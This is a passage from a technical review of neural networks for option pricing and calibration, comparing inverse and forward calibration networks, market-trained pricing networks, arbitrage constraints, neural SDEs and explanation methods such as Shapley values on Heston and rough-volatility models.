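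### Surfaces from another model

In 2019, Bayer and colleagues tested an inverse network on rough Bergomi, using the same grid of 88 implied volatilities as for their forward network and nearly the same parameter ranges. The network had 10,014 weights and began with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole surface. It recovered the parameters accurately on 6,000 test surfaces from the rough Bergomi simulator. Its largest errors came at very small H or very low volatility, where the simulated inputs are least reliable.

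They then generated surfaces from the two-factor Bergomi model, which has the same general form as rough Bergomi but has two mean-reverting processes driving its variance instead of a single rough one. Rough Bergomi can fit these surfaces closely but not exactly, as is also the case with real markets. They used the network to find the best rough Bergomi parameters and compared the resulting fit with that of a Levenberg-Marquardt calibration that simulated prices at every step.

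The slow calibration clearly performed better overall. The network did better on some surfaces, which the authors attributed to the similarity of some surfaces to those of rough Bergomi and to the difficulty of simulating accurate prices at very low variance. They concluded that the inverse network does not generalise properly and is harder to justify to risk managers.

The paper shows these errors in a scatter chart without an average, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. It also compares the network with full simulation, not with the forward network it recommends. A forward network should handle such surfaces better, but the experiment did not test this.

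### The opposite result in 2020

A year later, Roeder and Dimitroff (2020), in *Volatility model calibration with neural networks*, found that inverse networks came closer to the true parameters than the two-step method. They used five data sets that Horvath and colleagues had published with their forward networks, covering rough Bergomi, a one-factor volatility model and Heston, with 1,800 to 12,000 test surfaces each. The inverse networks were small, with 11,274 weights for the 11-parameter version of rough Bergomi, and did as well on test surfaces as on training surfaces. The Heston results were slightly weaker, possibly because very different Heston parameters can produce almost the same surface.

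Two preparations helped. The authors scaled each parameter to between 0 and 1 and gave the network an output function confined to that interval, so it could not return a value outside the allowed range. They also "whitened" the inputs, because neighbouring implied volatilities rise and fall together. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes these correlations and gives each transformed input the same variance.

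They wanted to remove the optimiser because portfolio simulations require a bank to recalibrate its models on every simulated path and date. With 10,000 paths and 100 dates, that is a million calibrations. At 40 milliseconds each, the upper limit that Bayer and colleagues reported for their forward network, these could take 11 hours. A network of similar size, evaluated once per calibration, would need about 15 seconds.

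The two papers are consistent. Bayer and colleagues also found that an inverse network works well on surfaces from its own model, and Roeder and Dimitroff tested only on such surfaces. They acknowledge that, by construction, the model can fit every surface in their data perfectly, and they ask what would happen if it could not fit the market's surface.

Their measure of success also favoured the inverse network, because they compared errors in the parameters, which its training minimises. The average squared error is smallest when the network's output for each surface is the average of all the parameter settings that could have produced that surface. A perfectly trained inverse network gives this average, so no optimiser can have a smaller average squared error on test data from the same distribution as the training data, however well the optimiser's parameters reproduce prices.

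### What a test set from the same generator cannot detect

Black-Scholes, which has one parameter, the volatility σ, illustrates the problem. Suppose the market quotes two options. The model gives both the same implied volatility, so every training and test surface has the form (σ, σ). If the network is a weighted sum a·x₁ + b·x₂ of the two quotes, any weights that add up to 1 return σ exactly.

| Network | Error on every test surface | Output for market quotes of 20% and 26% |
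|---|---|---|
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0 | 23% |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 14% |
| −x₁ + 2x₂ | 0 | 32% |

Least-squares calibration to the market quotes gives 23%. All three networks have a perfect test score, and a million more test surfaces would not distinguish them, because the two quotes would be equal in every surface. Rough Bergomi has four parameters to fit 88 implied volatilities, so a market surface can depart from the model in 84 directions, and the test set contains almost no information about any of them.

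A test set from the same generator as the training data measures interpolation. That is most of what a bank needs to know about a forward network, but it doesn't cover the conditions in which an inverse network is normally used.

Hernandez's added errors address this. If each quote in the toy model carries an independent random error of one volatility point, the error in the output has a standard deviation of 0.7 points for the network with equal weights and 2.2 points for the other two. Training on noisy quotes will therefore produce nearly equal weights, and so nearly the least-squares answer. This protects only against errors like the simulated ones, which in his case came from the estimation period.

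Whitening can make matters worse because it gives every transformed input the same variance, and so amplifies most the patterns that hardly vary in the training set. Suppose the gap between two neighbouring quotes has a standard deviation of 0.1 volatility points across the simulated surfaces, mostly from simulation noise, and the market's gap is one point from the simulated average. After whitening, the network can receive an input about ten standard deviations from the mean, far outside the training data.

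Roeder and Dimitroff proposed a different remedy, training on the results of a bank's standard calibrations, which include real surfaces and reflect the greater weight that banks give to options with strikes near the current price. Dimitroff, Roeder and Fries had reported very good results with such data for Heston in 2018. But Hernandez rejected this scheme for lack of examples, and it also fixes the option weights at training time. With an optimiser, a desk can change those weights on any day or leave out an option that has no quote, whereas the inverse networks described here need a complete grid every time. Roeder and Dimitroff also advised regular monitoring of the calibration error.

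### Direct comparisons since 2020

*Deep Calibration of Option Pricing Models* (Dadah, 2022) compares both designs with a conventional calibration on the one-factor and two-factor Hull-White models. It uses swaptions and caplets (options that cap the interest rate for a single period). The errors below are average relative errors in implied volatility after putting the calibrated parameters back into the model.

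| Model and method | Caplet error | Swaption error | Time per calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, inverse network | 0.093% | not used | 0.073 s |
| One factor, forward network | 0.0016% | not used | 7.27 s |
| One factor, conventional | 0.0025% | not used | 0.13 s |
| Two factors, inverse network | 2.88% | 0.34% | 0.078 s |
| Two factors, forward network | 0.10% | 0.02% | 7.85 s |
| Two factors, conventional | 0.07% | 0.02% | 204 s |

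The dissertation's summary table lists a caplet error of 2.28% for the inverse network and a swaption error of 0.04% for the conventional method. The forward network was slow because Dadah ran a training loop to calibrate it for each new day. This took far longer than the calibration times Bayer and colleagues reported.

For the two-factor model, none of the methods recovered the true parameters well, and the conventional optimiser did worse than the networks. But the optimiser reproduced caplet volatilities about 40 times more accurately than the inverse network. Roeder and Dimitroff's ranking is the reverse, and much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. A desk trades on prices and hedges, so the repricing error is more relevant.

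Dadah's test, which he describes as out-of-sample, used real South African yield curves, but he computed the option volatilities from the model itself, with parameters inside the training ranges. The 99 test curves came from the same period, March 2011 to October 2018, as the curves he used to estimate the covariance for his training data. The inverse network's 2.88% error was therefore measured under favourable conditions, and the test doesn't show how the network performs on data from another period or on surfaces that the model cannot fit.

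The latest detailed figures come from Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026), in *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*. They trained inverse networks of three types on Heston and rough Heston surfaces, then repriced the surfaces with the networks' parameters. These are the results for rough Heston with maturities from about a week to six months:

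| Network weights | Average parameter error | Median surface error (volatility points) | Mean surface error (volatility points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,878 | 0.0032 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 71,558 | 0.0039 | 0.17 | 1.30 |
| 390,662 | 0.0027 | 0.18 | 2.40 |

The largest network had the smallest parameter error but the largest mean surface error, twice that of a network with 1,878 weights. In every row the mean is at least seven times the median, so a small number of surfaces had very large errors. If one surface in 20 accounted for the gap between mean and median in the last row, those surfaces would be off by about 45 volatility points on average. Some of this error may come from the repricing, since the Fourier method used for rough Heston becomes unstable at short maturities. The same pattern appears in the Heston results, where the method is more dependable, but the mean there is only three to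 four times the median.

All these surfaces came from the model being calibrated, and the parameter ranges for rough Heston were narrow. The Hurst parameter H ranged from 0.129 to 0.177, which excludes the value of 0.081 that Baschetti and colleagues obtained for S&P 500 options with their own method. Afzali and colleagues name real market data, which is noisy and includes thinly traded options, as the next step.

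Other work accepts that a surface may not determine the parameters. In their 2026 study of rough Heston, Brigo and colleagues drew many parameter settings from the network's probability distribution and used each to price exotic options, including barrier options and contracts on realized variance. In simulations, the resulting price intervals contained the true price at least as often as they should, whereas prices from a single best setting could be materially unreliable for some contracts. The intervals account for uncertainty about the parameters and about the networks that price the exotics, but they assume that rough Heston is right. If rough Heston cannot produce the market's surface, the method still returns a distribution over rough Heston parameters, which is not necessarily wider.

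### Training on more than one model

Training on several generators may make a network more reliable on other surfaces. *Multi-Period Martingale Optimal Transport* (2026) provides some evidence from a related problem, in which a network helps to find a joint distribution of an asset's prices at several dates that agrees with option prices. When the training data came only from the Black-Scholes price process, the average pricing error was 5.5% on 120 cases from the S&P 500, Apple and Tesla between January and June 2025. Adding data from the Heston model and from Merton's model, which allows sudden jumps in the price, cut the error to 2.2%, which is still large for a trading desk.

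This approach requires extra calibrations to train an inverse network. A two-factor Bergomi surface has no true rough Bergomi parameters, so every such training example needs its own calibration to find the best fit. Calibrating by simulation would take far too long, but a forward network that takes 40 milliseconds per calibration would finish 100,000 in a little over an hour. A bank could therefore use a forward network to produce the training answers for an inverse one, and later to check the inverse network's results. The inverse network would then be worth building only where even 40 milliseconds is too slow, as in the portfolio simulations that Roeder and Dimitroff had in mind.

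## Networks trained on market prices without a pricing model

A network trained on market prices does not learn the parameters or pricing function of a stochastic model, so that model's errors in fitting the market cannot carry over to it. But it also loses the model's ability to give a reference price for any option on any day, keep prices free of arbitrage, and extend pricing from plain options to exotic ones.

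### Learning from quotes

Ruf and Wang name a 1994 paper by Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio as one of the first in the field and the most cited. Its network took two inputs, the asset price divided by the strike (the "moneyness") and the time to maturity, and returned the call price divided by the strike. In the usual form of the method, training looks for the network weights w that minimise

Σᵢ [F(Sᵢ/Kᵢ, Tᵢ; w) − Cᵢ/Kᵢ]²

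where Cᵢ is an observed price. A three-month call that trades at 4, with the asset and the strike both at 100, becomes an example with inputs 1 and 0.25 and a target of 0.04. Hutchinson and his co-authors tried the method on simulated Black-Scholes prices and on five years of S&P 500 options, and tested on later data than they trained on.

A stock index drifts upwards over the years, so a network that takes the index level as an input soon receives levels that were not in its training data. Moneyness, the index level divided by the strike, stays in much the same range. Ruf and Wang found in their own experiments that using moneyness significantly improved results on unseen data.

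The two inputs leave out volatility, which changes from month to month. Under Black-Scholes, a three-month call with the asset and the strike at 100 is worth 2.99 at a volatility of 15% and 5.98 at 30%. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the network can at best return the average, 4.49, which is 50% too high when volatility is 15% and 25% too low when it is 30%. Some researchers, including Hutchinson and his co-authors, retrain the network on a rolling window of recent data. Others add a third input, a volatility estimate taken from past returns, other options' implied volatilities, a published volatility index or a forecasting model. Ruf and Wang warn that a study's conclusions often depend on which estimate it uses.

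### Testing without a reference price

If an option did not trade, there is no market price to compare with a market-trained network's price. Hutchinson and his co-authors introduced a test that instead measures how well the network hedges. The tester sells an option at its market price, holds the number of shares given by the network's delta, borrows or lends the difference, and adjusts the position until maturity. A perfect hedge would leave the position with a value V(T) of zero at maturity, so the average of e^(−rT)·|V(T)| over many options, called the mean absolute tracking error, measures how far the network's hedges fall short. Even the best delta leaves some error between adjustments, so the result means little unless it is compared with another method's.

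How well a network appears to perform depends largely on the model it is compared with. Most studies use Black-Scholes with a volatility estimated from past returns, which is easy to beat because option prices reflect expected volatility. Ruf and Wang cite a 2006 study by Blynski and Faseruk in which the network outperformed Black-Scholes with historical volatility but underperformed it with implied volatility.

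Simpler methods can match most of a neural network's advantage over Black-Scholes in hedging. In *Hedging with Linear Regressions and Neural Networks*, Ruf and Wang (2020) trained a network, HedgeNet, that outputs the hedge ratio directly and minimises the hedging error instead of the pricing error. On S&P 500 and Euro Stoxx 50 options, its mean squared hedging error was significantly lower than that of Black-Scholes, but simple linear regressions brought a similar benefit. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) describes an even simpler rule from that work, holding 0.9 times the Black-Scholes delta for calls and 1.1 times for puts. On the test data, this rule beat 14 of 16 models with daily adjustment, including every neural network, and all 16 with adjustment every two days.

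The rule works because volatility tends to fall when the index rises, which is known as the leverage effect. A call then gains less than its Black-Scholes delta implies, and a put loses more. Two fixed numbers account for most of this effect, so a network has little left to learn.

### Information leakage

How much a random split leaks depends on how many near-copies of each test quote end up in the training set. The S&P 500 put data in Brini, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices*, contain about 7.4 million quotes from 1996 to 2022, or roughly 1,100 per trading day. If a researcher put a random 80% of them in the training set, each test quote would have some 870 companions from the same day there, many with neighbouring strikes. Most contracts would also appear again with a day more or less to run. (Brini and colleagues split their data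 by date and so avoid this.)

The network can exploit the overlap without the date as an input, because the index level, interest rate and dividend yield together identify the day. They are the same for every option on a given day, and the combination almost never recurs. Suppose each day's implied volatilities lie above or below the network's general estimate by a common amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, and single quotes scatter around that day's level by 0.5 points. On a new date the typical error is √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3 points. Under a random split, a flexible network can learn each day's level from that day's 870 training quotes, and the test error drops towards 0.5 points, about a sixth of the error on new dates.

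In Ruf and Wang's table of the literature, 19 entries used a random split, and more than 40 others have a question mark in that column. The review does not estimate how much the leak inflated the results. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) measures the effect in backtests of trading strategies, a neighbouring field, and finds that it varies with the model. Under one timing violation on Chinese data, the study's measure of inflated performance was 26.0 for a tree-based model and 10.8 for a transformer, a type of neural network. Comparing two models on the same leaky data therefore does not cancel the effect, and can rank them wrongly.

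Data cleaning can also leak future information. A hedging study needs each option's price on the following day, and dropping options without one uses information a trader would not have had.

*Deep Learning-Enhanced Calibration of the Heston Model* calibrates Heston conventionally and then trains a small network to correct the resulting prices. On S&P 500 options from 7 February 2025, all within three days of expiry, the correction cut the root-mean-square error on test quotes from 10.21 to 0.55. The training and test quotes came from the same session, so this was not an out-of-time test, and the paper does not include details of how they were divided. A desk could not reuse the paper's two networks on another day, because one takes only the strike as input and the other only the Heston price, so neither receives the index level or the time to maturity.

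A second data set, on S&P 500 Mini options with 39 days to run, probably comes from about the same time as the first. The paper gives its evaluation date as 20 March 2025, but that is more likely the expiry date, since it falls 39 days after 9 February, the Sunday following the first session. The underlying price of 6,049.50 is also within 0.4% of the earlier one. In any case, the paper trained the networks afresh on the new data.

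The benchmark was also weak. On the second training set, Heston's root-mean-square error was 138.60 and its average absolute error was 138.55. These are so close that nearly every price must have been off by about the same amount, which suggests a fault in the set-up more than a limit of the Heston model. A network can easily correct a constant error.

### Twenty-four years of later dates

Brini and colleagues ran a far more demanding test, in which the network receives no option prices from the day being priced, because they wanted a pricing rule that could be applied along simulated future paths of the index. The network's six inputs are the index level, strike, time to maturity, interest rate, dividend yield and a volatility forecast from a GARCH model of past index returns. Some versions also receive the Black-Scholes price computed from these inputs. The six-input network has two hidden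 layers of four units each and only 53 weights. They trained separate networks for out-of-the-money puts, whose strike is below the index, and for in-the-money puts.

The networks were first trained on three years of data and tested on the next six months. The test period then moved forward six months at a time, giving 48 test periods from early 1999 to late 2022. In the expanding version, the training set starts in 1996 and grows with each step. In the rolling version, it always covers the three years before the test period. The error is the average percentage gap between the network's price and the market price.

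Errors grow quickly as the strike moves away from the index. These are the medians over the 48 periods for out-of-the-money puts, worked out from the study's tables, for the six-input network with expanding training:

| Index above the strike by | Network error | Black-Scholes error |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10% to 20% | 37% | 77% |
| 20% to 30% | 47% | 90% |
| 30% to 50% | 72% | 96% |

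The network is clearly better than Black-Scholes with a GARCH volatility, but an error of 23% on the easiest group is far too large for quoting prices. Part of the pattern comes from the training objective, which measures errors in dollars. An error of 25 cents adds the same amount to the objective for a 10-cent option as for a 100-dollar one, although it is 250% of the first price and 0.25% of the second. The percentage measure also limits the error on a price that is too low to 100%, which is why Black-Scholes stays just below that figure, but sets no limit for a price that is too high. In the first half of 2001, the network's average error on options that Black-Scholes valued below 7.5 cents was 2,648%.

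The study does not report errors by maturity. It also excludes options with less than a month to run, so it provides no evidence on the short maturities where forward networks had their largest errors.

For out-of-the-money puts, the six-input network had a larger error than Black-Scholes in 12 of the 48 periods under each training scheme, although the paper describes the network as consistently better than its competitors. With rolling training, all 12 periods fell between 2000 and the first half of 2009. The worst was the first half of 2003, when the network's error was 445%, against 37% for Black-Scholes. From the second half of 2009, the rolling network had a smaller error than Black-Scholes in every period, including the market crash of early 2020 (35% against 75%).

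In most of the periods the rolling network lost, it had failed to fit its own training data, so changing markets are unlikely to be the main cause of the bad years. Its training error was above 130% in 11 of the 12 lost periods and never above 53% in the other 36. A reviewer could therefore have rejected most of the failed networks before seeing any test data. One possible cause is the activation function, which returns zero for negative inputs. A unit whose input is negative for every example stops learning, and each lost unit matters more in a layer of only four. The same thing happened with in-the-money puts as late as 2017, a calm year. In the second half, the rolling network's test error was 91%, against 6% for Black-Scholes, after a training error of 60%. Training from several random starts and discarding the poor fits would be an easy precaution.

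The twelfth lost period, the first half of 2008, is a real failure on new conditions. A network trained on data from 2005 to 2007 had an error of 46% in training and 155% in that period. The expanding network, whose training data included the turbulent years around 2000, had an error of 53%, close to the 49% of Black-Scholes.

Longer histories helped there but did not fully solve the problem. The expanding network had errors above 100% in late 2012 and early 2013, although its training error was about 50%. Using separate inputs for index and strike may have contributed. The index roughly tripled between 1999 and 2022, so many test periods contained index levels higher than any in the training set. Using moneyness instead would have avoided this. Ruf and Wang call the right length of training window an open question, and these results do not settle it.

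### Arbitrage violations and their remedies

The network in the S&P 500 study sometimes violates no-arbitrage conditions, although according to the abstract it delivers arbitrage-free prices even though nothing in its training requires them. The study varied the strike or maturity of each of 123,587 options, held the other inputs fixed, and measured the change in the network's price. For puts, the price should rise with the strike and be convex in it. It failed to rise in 6.5% of cases and failed to be convex in 4.9%, even though the check ignored deviations under five cents and counted a convexity failure only if it persisted over two steps. The study also uses separate networks for puts with strikes above and below the index, and their prices may not match where the strike equals the index.

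The price also failed to rise with maturity in 17.1% of cases, but some of these prices may be correct, because these puts, which the holder can exercise only at maturity, are sometimes worth less when the maturity is longer. With the index at 100, a strike of 140, an interest rate of 4%, no dividends and a volatility of 20%, a one-month put is worth about 39.5 and a one-year put about 35.2, because the holder waits longer for the strike price. Most of the failures appeared when the authors shortened the maturity substantially.

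Itkin's remedy in 2019 for the violations he found was a penalty in the training objective. For calls on a share that pays no dividends, such a penalty can take the form

λ · Σ [max(0, ∂F/∂K)² + max(0, −∂²F/∂K²)² + max(0, −∂F/∂T)²]

where F is the network's price and each term is zero when its condition holds. Choosing λ is harder than it looks. In the earlier example of an arbitrage, calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 9 and 3. The estimated second derivative at the middle strike is (14 − 18 + 3)/10² = −0.01, and its square is 0.0001, the same as the squared error of a price that is wrong by one cent. Unless λ is large, the network gives up almost nothing by leaving the arbitrage in place. If λ is very large, the penalty can distort prices that were accurate.

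A penalty also acts only at the points where training evaluates it. Yang and colleagues (2017) and Zheng and colleagues (2019) added synthetic options for training, which can cover strikes and maturities with few quotes. The network may still violate the conditions between and beyond those points.

A hard constraint provides one through the architecture. Ruf and Wang credit Dugas and colleagues, whose work dates from 2001, with the first network of this kind. A simple version for calls is

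F(K, T) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ln(1 + e^(bⱼ − cⱼK)) · 1/(1 + e^(−dⱼ − gⱼT))

with aⱼ, cⱼ and gⱼ forced to be positive. The logarithmic factor falls as the strike rises and is convex in it. The last factor rises with maturity. Positive multiples and sums preserve all three properties, so the conditions hold for every strike and maturity, including those outside the training range. Other limits need their own check, such as the rule that a call on a share without dividends cannot cost less than S − K.

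Prices can satisfy the no-arbitrage conditions and still be wrong. Black-Scholes with one volatility for all options satisfies every condition, yet its median error was at least 41% in each group of the S&P 500 test. A network that passes an arbitrage check meets a minimum requirement, but it still needs out-of-time tests to show how accurate it is.

### Neural stochastic differential equations

Call prices at every strike for one maturity determine the probability distribution of the asset's price on that date. A market-trained network can therefore also price an option that pays 1 if the asset ends above K, since that option's value is the rate at which the call price falls as the strike rises. It cannot price a barrier option, because it does not model how the asset's prices on different dates are related.

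A neural stochastic differential equation supplies the connection. It keeps the structure of a stochastic model, but networks take the place of the formulas inside it. With zero interest rates, a version with random volatility is

dS = S · a(t, S, V; w) dW

dV = b(t, S, V; w) dt + c(t, S, V; w) dB

where V is a hidden factor that drives volatility, dW and dB are random shocks that may be correlated, and a, b and c are network outputs. Heston is the special case in which a is the square root of V, b pulls V back to a fixed level, and c is proportional to the square root of V. Training simulates paths, averages the payoffs to get prices, and adjusts the network weights w until the prices match market quotes. Brini and colleagues mention a 2024 framework of this type by Fan and Sirignano.

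Every price is an average payoff under a single process, so the prices are consistent with one another apart from simulation error, and the same paths can price an exotic option. The drawbacks are the computation needed to simulate paths during training and the large number of weights compared with the number of quotes. Ruf and Wang see an advantage here in calibrating a conventional model, because it means choosing fewer than five to ten parameters instead of solving an open-ended fitting problem.

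A close fit to vanilla prices says little about the exotic prices, as a small example shows. An asset starts at 100 and moves to 90 or 110 on the first date, with equal probability. Two models then disagree about the second date:

| Price on the first date | Model A, second date | Model B, second date |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 (½) or 120 (½) | 80 (¼) or 120 (¾) |
| 90 | 80 (¾) or 120 (¼) | 80 (½) or 100 (½) |

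Both models give the second-date prices 80, 100 and 120 the probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so they give every vanilla option on either date the same price. A call with a strike of 100 for the second date costs 7.5 in each. If a barrier cancels the call when the asset is at 90 on the first date, the call is worth ½ · ½ · 20 = 5 in model A and ½ · ¾ · 20 = 7.5 in model B. A neural stochastic differential equation trained on the vanilla prices could end up at either model or anywhere between them.

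An informative test is to train the network on one payoff and use it to price another. A bank can generate vanilla prices from a known model, train the network on those alone, and compare its barrier prices with the known model's. With market data, the bank usually has no barrier quotes for comparison, but it can train several networks from different random starts, keep those that fit the vanilla quotes equally well, and compare their barrier prices. A wide spread means that the vanilla quotes do not determine the barrier price. A conventional stochastic model would determine it, but through assumptions about how volatility moves, which a reviewer can read and dispute. If the bank has a few reliable barrier quotes, adding them to the training objective narrows the range, but the bank then needs a third payoff for the test.

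## What a network's weights do and do not tell a reviewer

A reviewer can dispute a stochastic model's assumptions because its parameters have meanings. The Heston model has five: the starting variance, the long-run variance, the speed at which variance reverts to its long-run level, the volatility of volatility, and the correlation between shocks to the price and shocks to the variance. *Full and fast calibration of the Heston stochastic volatility model* (Cui, del Baño Rollin and Germano, 2015) links each parameter to the shape of the implied volatility surface. The starting variance sets the height of the smile, and the correlation sets its tilt. The volatility of volatility and the speed of reversion set its curvature. The gap between the starting and long-run variance determines how the smile changes with maturity.

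These links allow simple checks. The starting variance should be close to the squared implied volatility of an option with a month or two to run and a strike at the current price. If that volatility is 20%, a calibrated value of 0.04 is plausible and 0.09 needs an explanation. A positive correlation for a stock index would also be suspicious, since index volatility tends to rise when the index falls.

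A reviewer cannot check a single network weight on its own. The weight multiplies the output that one unit passes to another, and its effect on the price depends on all the other weights.

### Many sets of weights, one function

A network with one input and one hidden layer of 30 units computes

F(x) = a₁·g(b₁x + c₁) + a₂·g(b₂x + c₂) + … + a₃₀·g(b₃₀x + c₃₀)

where g is the activation function and a, b and c are weights. The order of the terms does not affect the sum. Swapping the first two units, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but leaves F(x) the same for every x. Thirty units have 30! orderings, or about 2.7 × 10³². *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this result to work from the early 1990s and gives the rule for deeper networks, which is to multiply the counts for the separate layers. A network with three hidden layers of 30 units, as Bayer and colleagues describe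 theirs for rough Bergomi, therefore has at least 1.8 × 10⁹⁷ equivalent sets of weights.

Reordering the units in a layer leaves a network's output unchanged with any activation function. Some activation functions also allow rescaling, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains. If g returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, then 2·g(3x) equals 20·g(0.3x) for every x. The size of a weight then doesn't show how important it is, since a unit's outgoing weights can be large only because its incoming ones are small. The 53-weight networks that Brini and colleagues trained on S&P 500 options use this activation function. Their two layers of four units have 576 orderings, and each of the eight units can be rescaled by any positive number.

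Retraining a network from a different random start usually produces a slightly different function, with weights that are not just a reordering of the old ones. Comparing the weights of the old and new versions cannot show whether prices have changed, because every weight can differ while the prices stay the same. A reviewer therefore has to price the same options with both versions, including some near the edge of the training range.

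A reviewer can still use the weights to reproduce the network's prices exactly and compute their exact derivatives. If the network has hard constraints, the reviewer can also use the weights to prove some of its properties. For example, the call-price formula that rules out arbitrage across strikes and maturities works only if certain weights are positive, which the reviewer can check directly.

### What each design leaves to read

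With a forward network, calibration still produces the stochastic model's own parameters, and the checks on starting variance and correlation still work. Bayer and colleagues consider this an overwhelming advantage for risk management. The network's outputs are prices under a known model, so a bank can test them against its existing numerical method and still apply what it has learned about the model over the years.

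An inverse network also returns model parameters that a reviewer can interpret, but how it derives them from quotes is opaque, whereas an optimiser chooses them by a stated criterion. A network trained on market data has no pricing-model parameters, so a reviewer can only study how its output responds to its inputs.

### Stochastic models can be ambiguous too

Readable parameters are less informative if very different values fit the market equally well. In the Heston model, the volatility of volatility and the speed of mean reversion can offset each other. For example, raising the volatility of volatility from 0.3 to 0.6 and the speed from 2 to 4 makes shocks to the variance twice as large, but they fade twice as fast. If the starting variance equals the long-run variance, this changes the standard deviation of the average variance over five years by only about 4%, but raises it by 86% over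 0.1 years. A reviewer can therefore tell the two settings apart using short-dated option prices, but barely using long-dated ones.

Cui and colleagues described the calibration error around the best fit as a narrow valley with a flat bottom. In their main example, the curvature in the steepest direction was about four million times that in the flattest, which makes the valley roughly 2,000 times as long as it is wide. The error was least sensitive to the correlation and the speed of mean reversion.

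Their results also show that the ambiguity has limits. They generated option prices from known Heston parameters, and an optimiser started from random guesses recovered those parameters in 9,843 of 10,000 trials. They attribute earlier reports of several competing solutions to optimisers that stopped too early on the valley floor. But these prices had no noise, and the optimiser ran until the total pricing error was below 10⁻¹⁰ for an asset priced at 1. Market quotes and forward networks are far less precise, so with either, many points along the valley floor fit about equally well.

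In their 2026 study of the rough Heston model, Brigo and colleagues trained an inverse network that recovered the model's parameters accurately on average, then used its estimates to price exotic options. The price was off by more than 1% in 6% of cases for forward-start options (whose strike depends on the asset price at a later date), 17% for barrier options and 22% for options on realized variance. Errors above 5% were rare except for options on realized variance, where they occurred in 4% of cases. Some of the error comes from the separate networks that priced the exotic options.

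Reordering a network's hidden units along with their weights is harmless because every option keeps the same price. Two sets of Heston parameters that fit vanilla options equally well, however, can give different prices for an exotic option. Because the Heston model has only five parameters, with known trade-offs between them, a reviewer can price the exotic under several sets that fit and report the range.

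### Explaining a network through its inputs

Because a network's weights cannot be interpreted one by one, researchers have tried to explain networks by measuring which inputs drive the output. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) tested four such methods on networks that estimate the Heston model's parameters from option data. Theory indicates which options should matter for each parameter.

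One study generated 10,000 Heston surfaces, each with 88 implied volatilities (11 strikes and eight maturities), and kept 1,500 for testing. It compared a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, with a convolutional one. The fully connected network had 10,396 weights and the convolutional network had 19,825. After its convolutional layer, the second network kept only the largest value in each small block, which discards information. The fully connected network was more accurate, with an average test error for the starting variance of 1.07%, against 6.47% for the convolutional one.

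Three of the methods are local, which means that they explain one output at a time:

- LIME changes the input surface slightly many times, runs the network on each version, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with more weight on the versions closest to the original. The coefficients are the explanation.
- DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output for a reference surface, and passes the differences back from the network's output to its inputs in proportion to each unit's contribution.
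- Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the output itself, which amounts to using zero as the reference for every unit.

The paper concluded that the local methods generally did not match financial intuition. LIME did worst. The options it marked as important were scattered over the surface without a pattern, and its results can change from run to run because it relies on random samples. The evidence against the other two local methods is weaker. For both networks, relevance propagation marked short maturities and extreme strikes as important, and in theory these options carry much of the information about correlation and the volatility of volatility. Its averaged maps also covered all five parameters at once, so the paper could not compare them with the theory for each parameter, as it did with Shapley values.

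### Shapley values

The fourth method uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Shapley (1953) proposed for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the inputs as the players, and the difference between the network's output for one surface and its average output as the winnings. Each input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added to those already included, over every order in which the inputs could be added. Inputs not yet added take their average values, or values from a sample of other surfaces.

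Suppose an inverse network estimates volatility from a short-dated quote and a long-dated one. These are its outputs for one surface:

| Quotes at their actual values | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Short-dated only | 26% |
| Long-dated only | 21% |
| Both | 30% |

If the short-dated quote is added first, it contributes 6 points and the long-dated quote contributes 4. If the long-dated quote is added first, it contributes 1 point and the short-dated quote contributes 9. Each quote's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 7.5 points for the short-dated quote and 2.5 for the long-dated one. The two values add up to 10 points, the difference between 30% and 20%.

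For M inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all groups of inputs that exclude input i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. With 88 inputs there are about 3 × 10²⁶ groups, so software estimates the values from a sample. The most common method of this kind is SHAP.

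Brigo and colleagues averaged the size of the Shapley values over the 1,500 test surfaces and compared the results with theory:

| Heston parameter | Options that should matter | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | Short maturities, strikes near the current price | As expected | Some longer maturities too |
| Correlation | Short maturities, far strikes | As expected | As expected |
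| Volatility of volatility | Short maturities, far strikes | As expected | Mostly strikes near the current price |
| Long-run variance | Long maturities | As expected | As expected |
| Speed of mean reversion | Those that show the smile flattening with maturity | Far strikes, short and long maturities | Far strikes, short and long maturities |

They suggest using Shapley values to choose between network designs. In this experiment, the test errors already pointed to the same network, so the Shapley values supported the choice but were not needed to make it. Two networks are also too few to establish that sensible Shapley values go with accurate calibration.

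The contrast between local and global methods is less sharp than the study suggests. A Shapley value also explains a single output. It becomes a global measure only when averaged over many surfaces, and the study averaged the results of the local methods too.

### Explanations of rough-volatility networks

Theory gives less complete guidance on what the explanations should look like for rough volatility. Afzali and colleagues (2026) found that their inverse networks for Heston and rough Heston relied mostly on short maturities and far strikes. On one rough Heston grid, networks with 1,526 and 376,326 weights produced broadly similar maps, although they caution that this comparison does not guarantee robustness.

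Their inputs were whitened, so each one was a mixture of quotes, and they warn against reading the maps as scores for individual options. The same caution applies to the fully connected network in the 2020 Heston study because its inputs were also whitened.

They also used a variant called νSHAP, which measures whether a group of inputs is enough to determine the output. A group passes if, in a background sample of 100 surfaces, all those close to the explained surface on that group's inputs also give a similar output. νSHAP spread importance widely over the surface, which they interpret as a sign that many quotes carry the same information. They acknowledge that a group passes automatically if no background surface is close to the explained one on those inputs. This probably happened often. If the whitened inputs were independent and roughly normal, about three of the 100 surfaces would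 be close on any one input, and usually none would be close on two.

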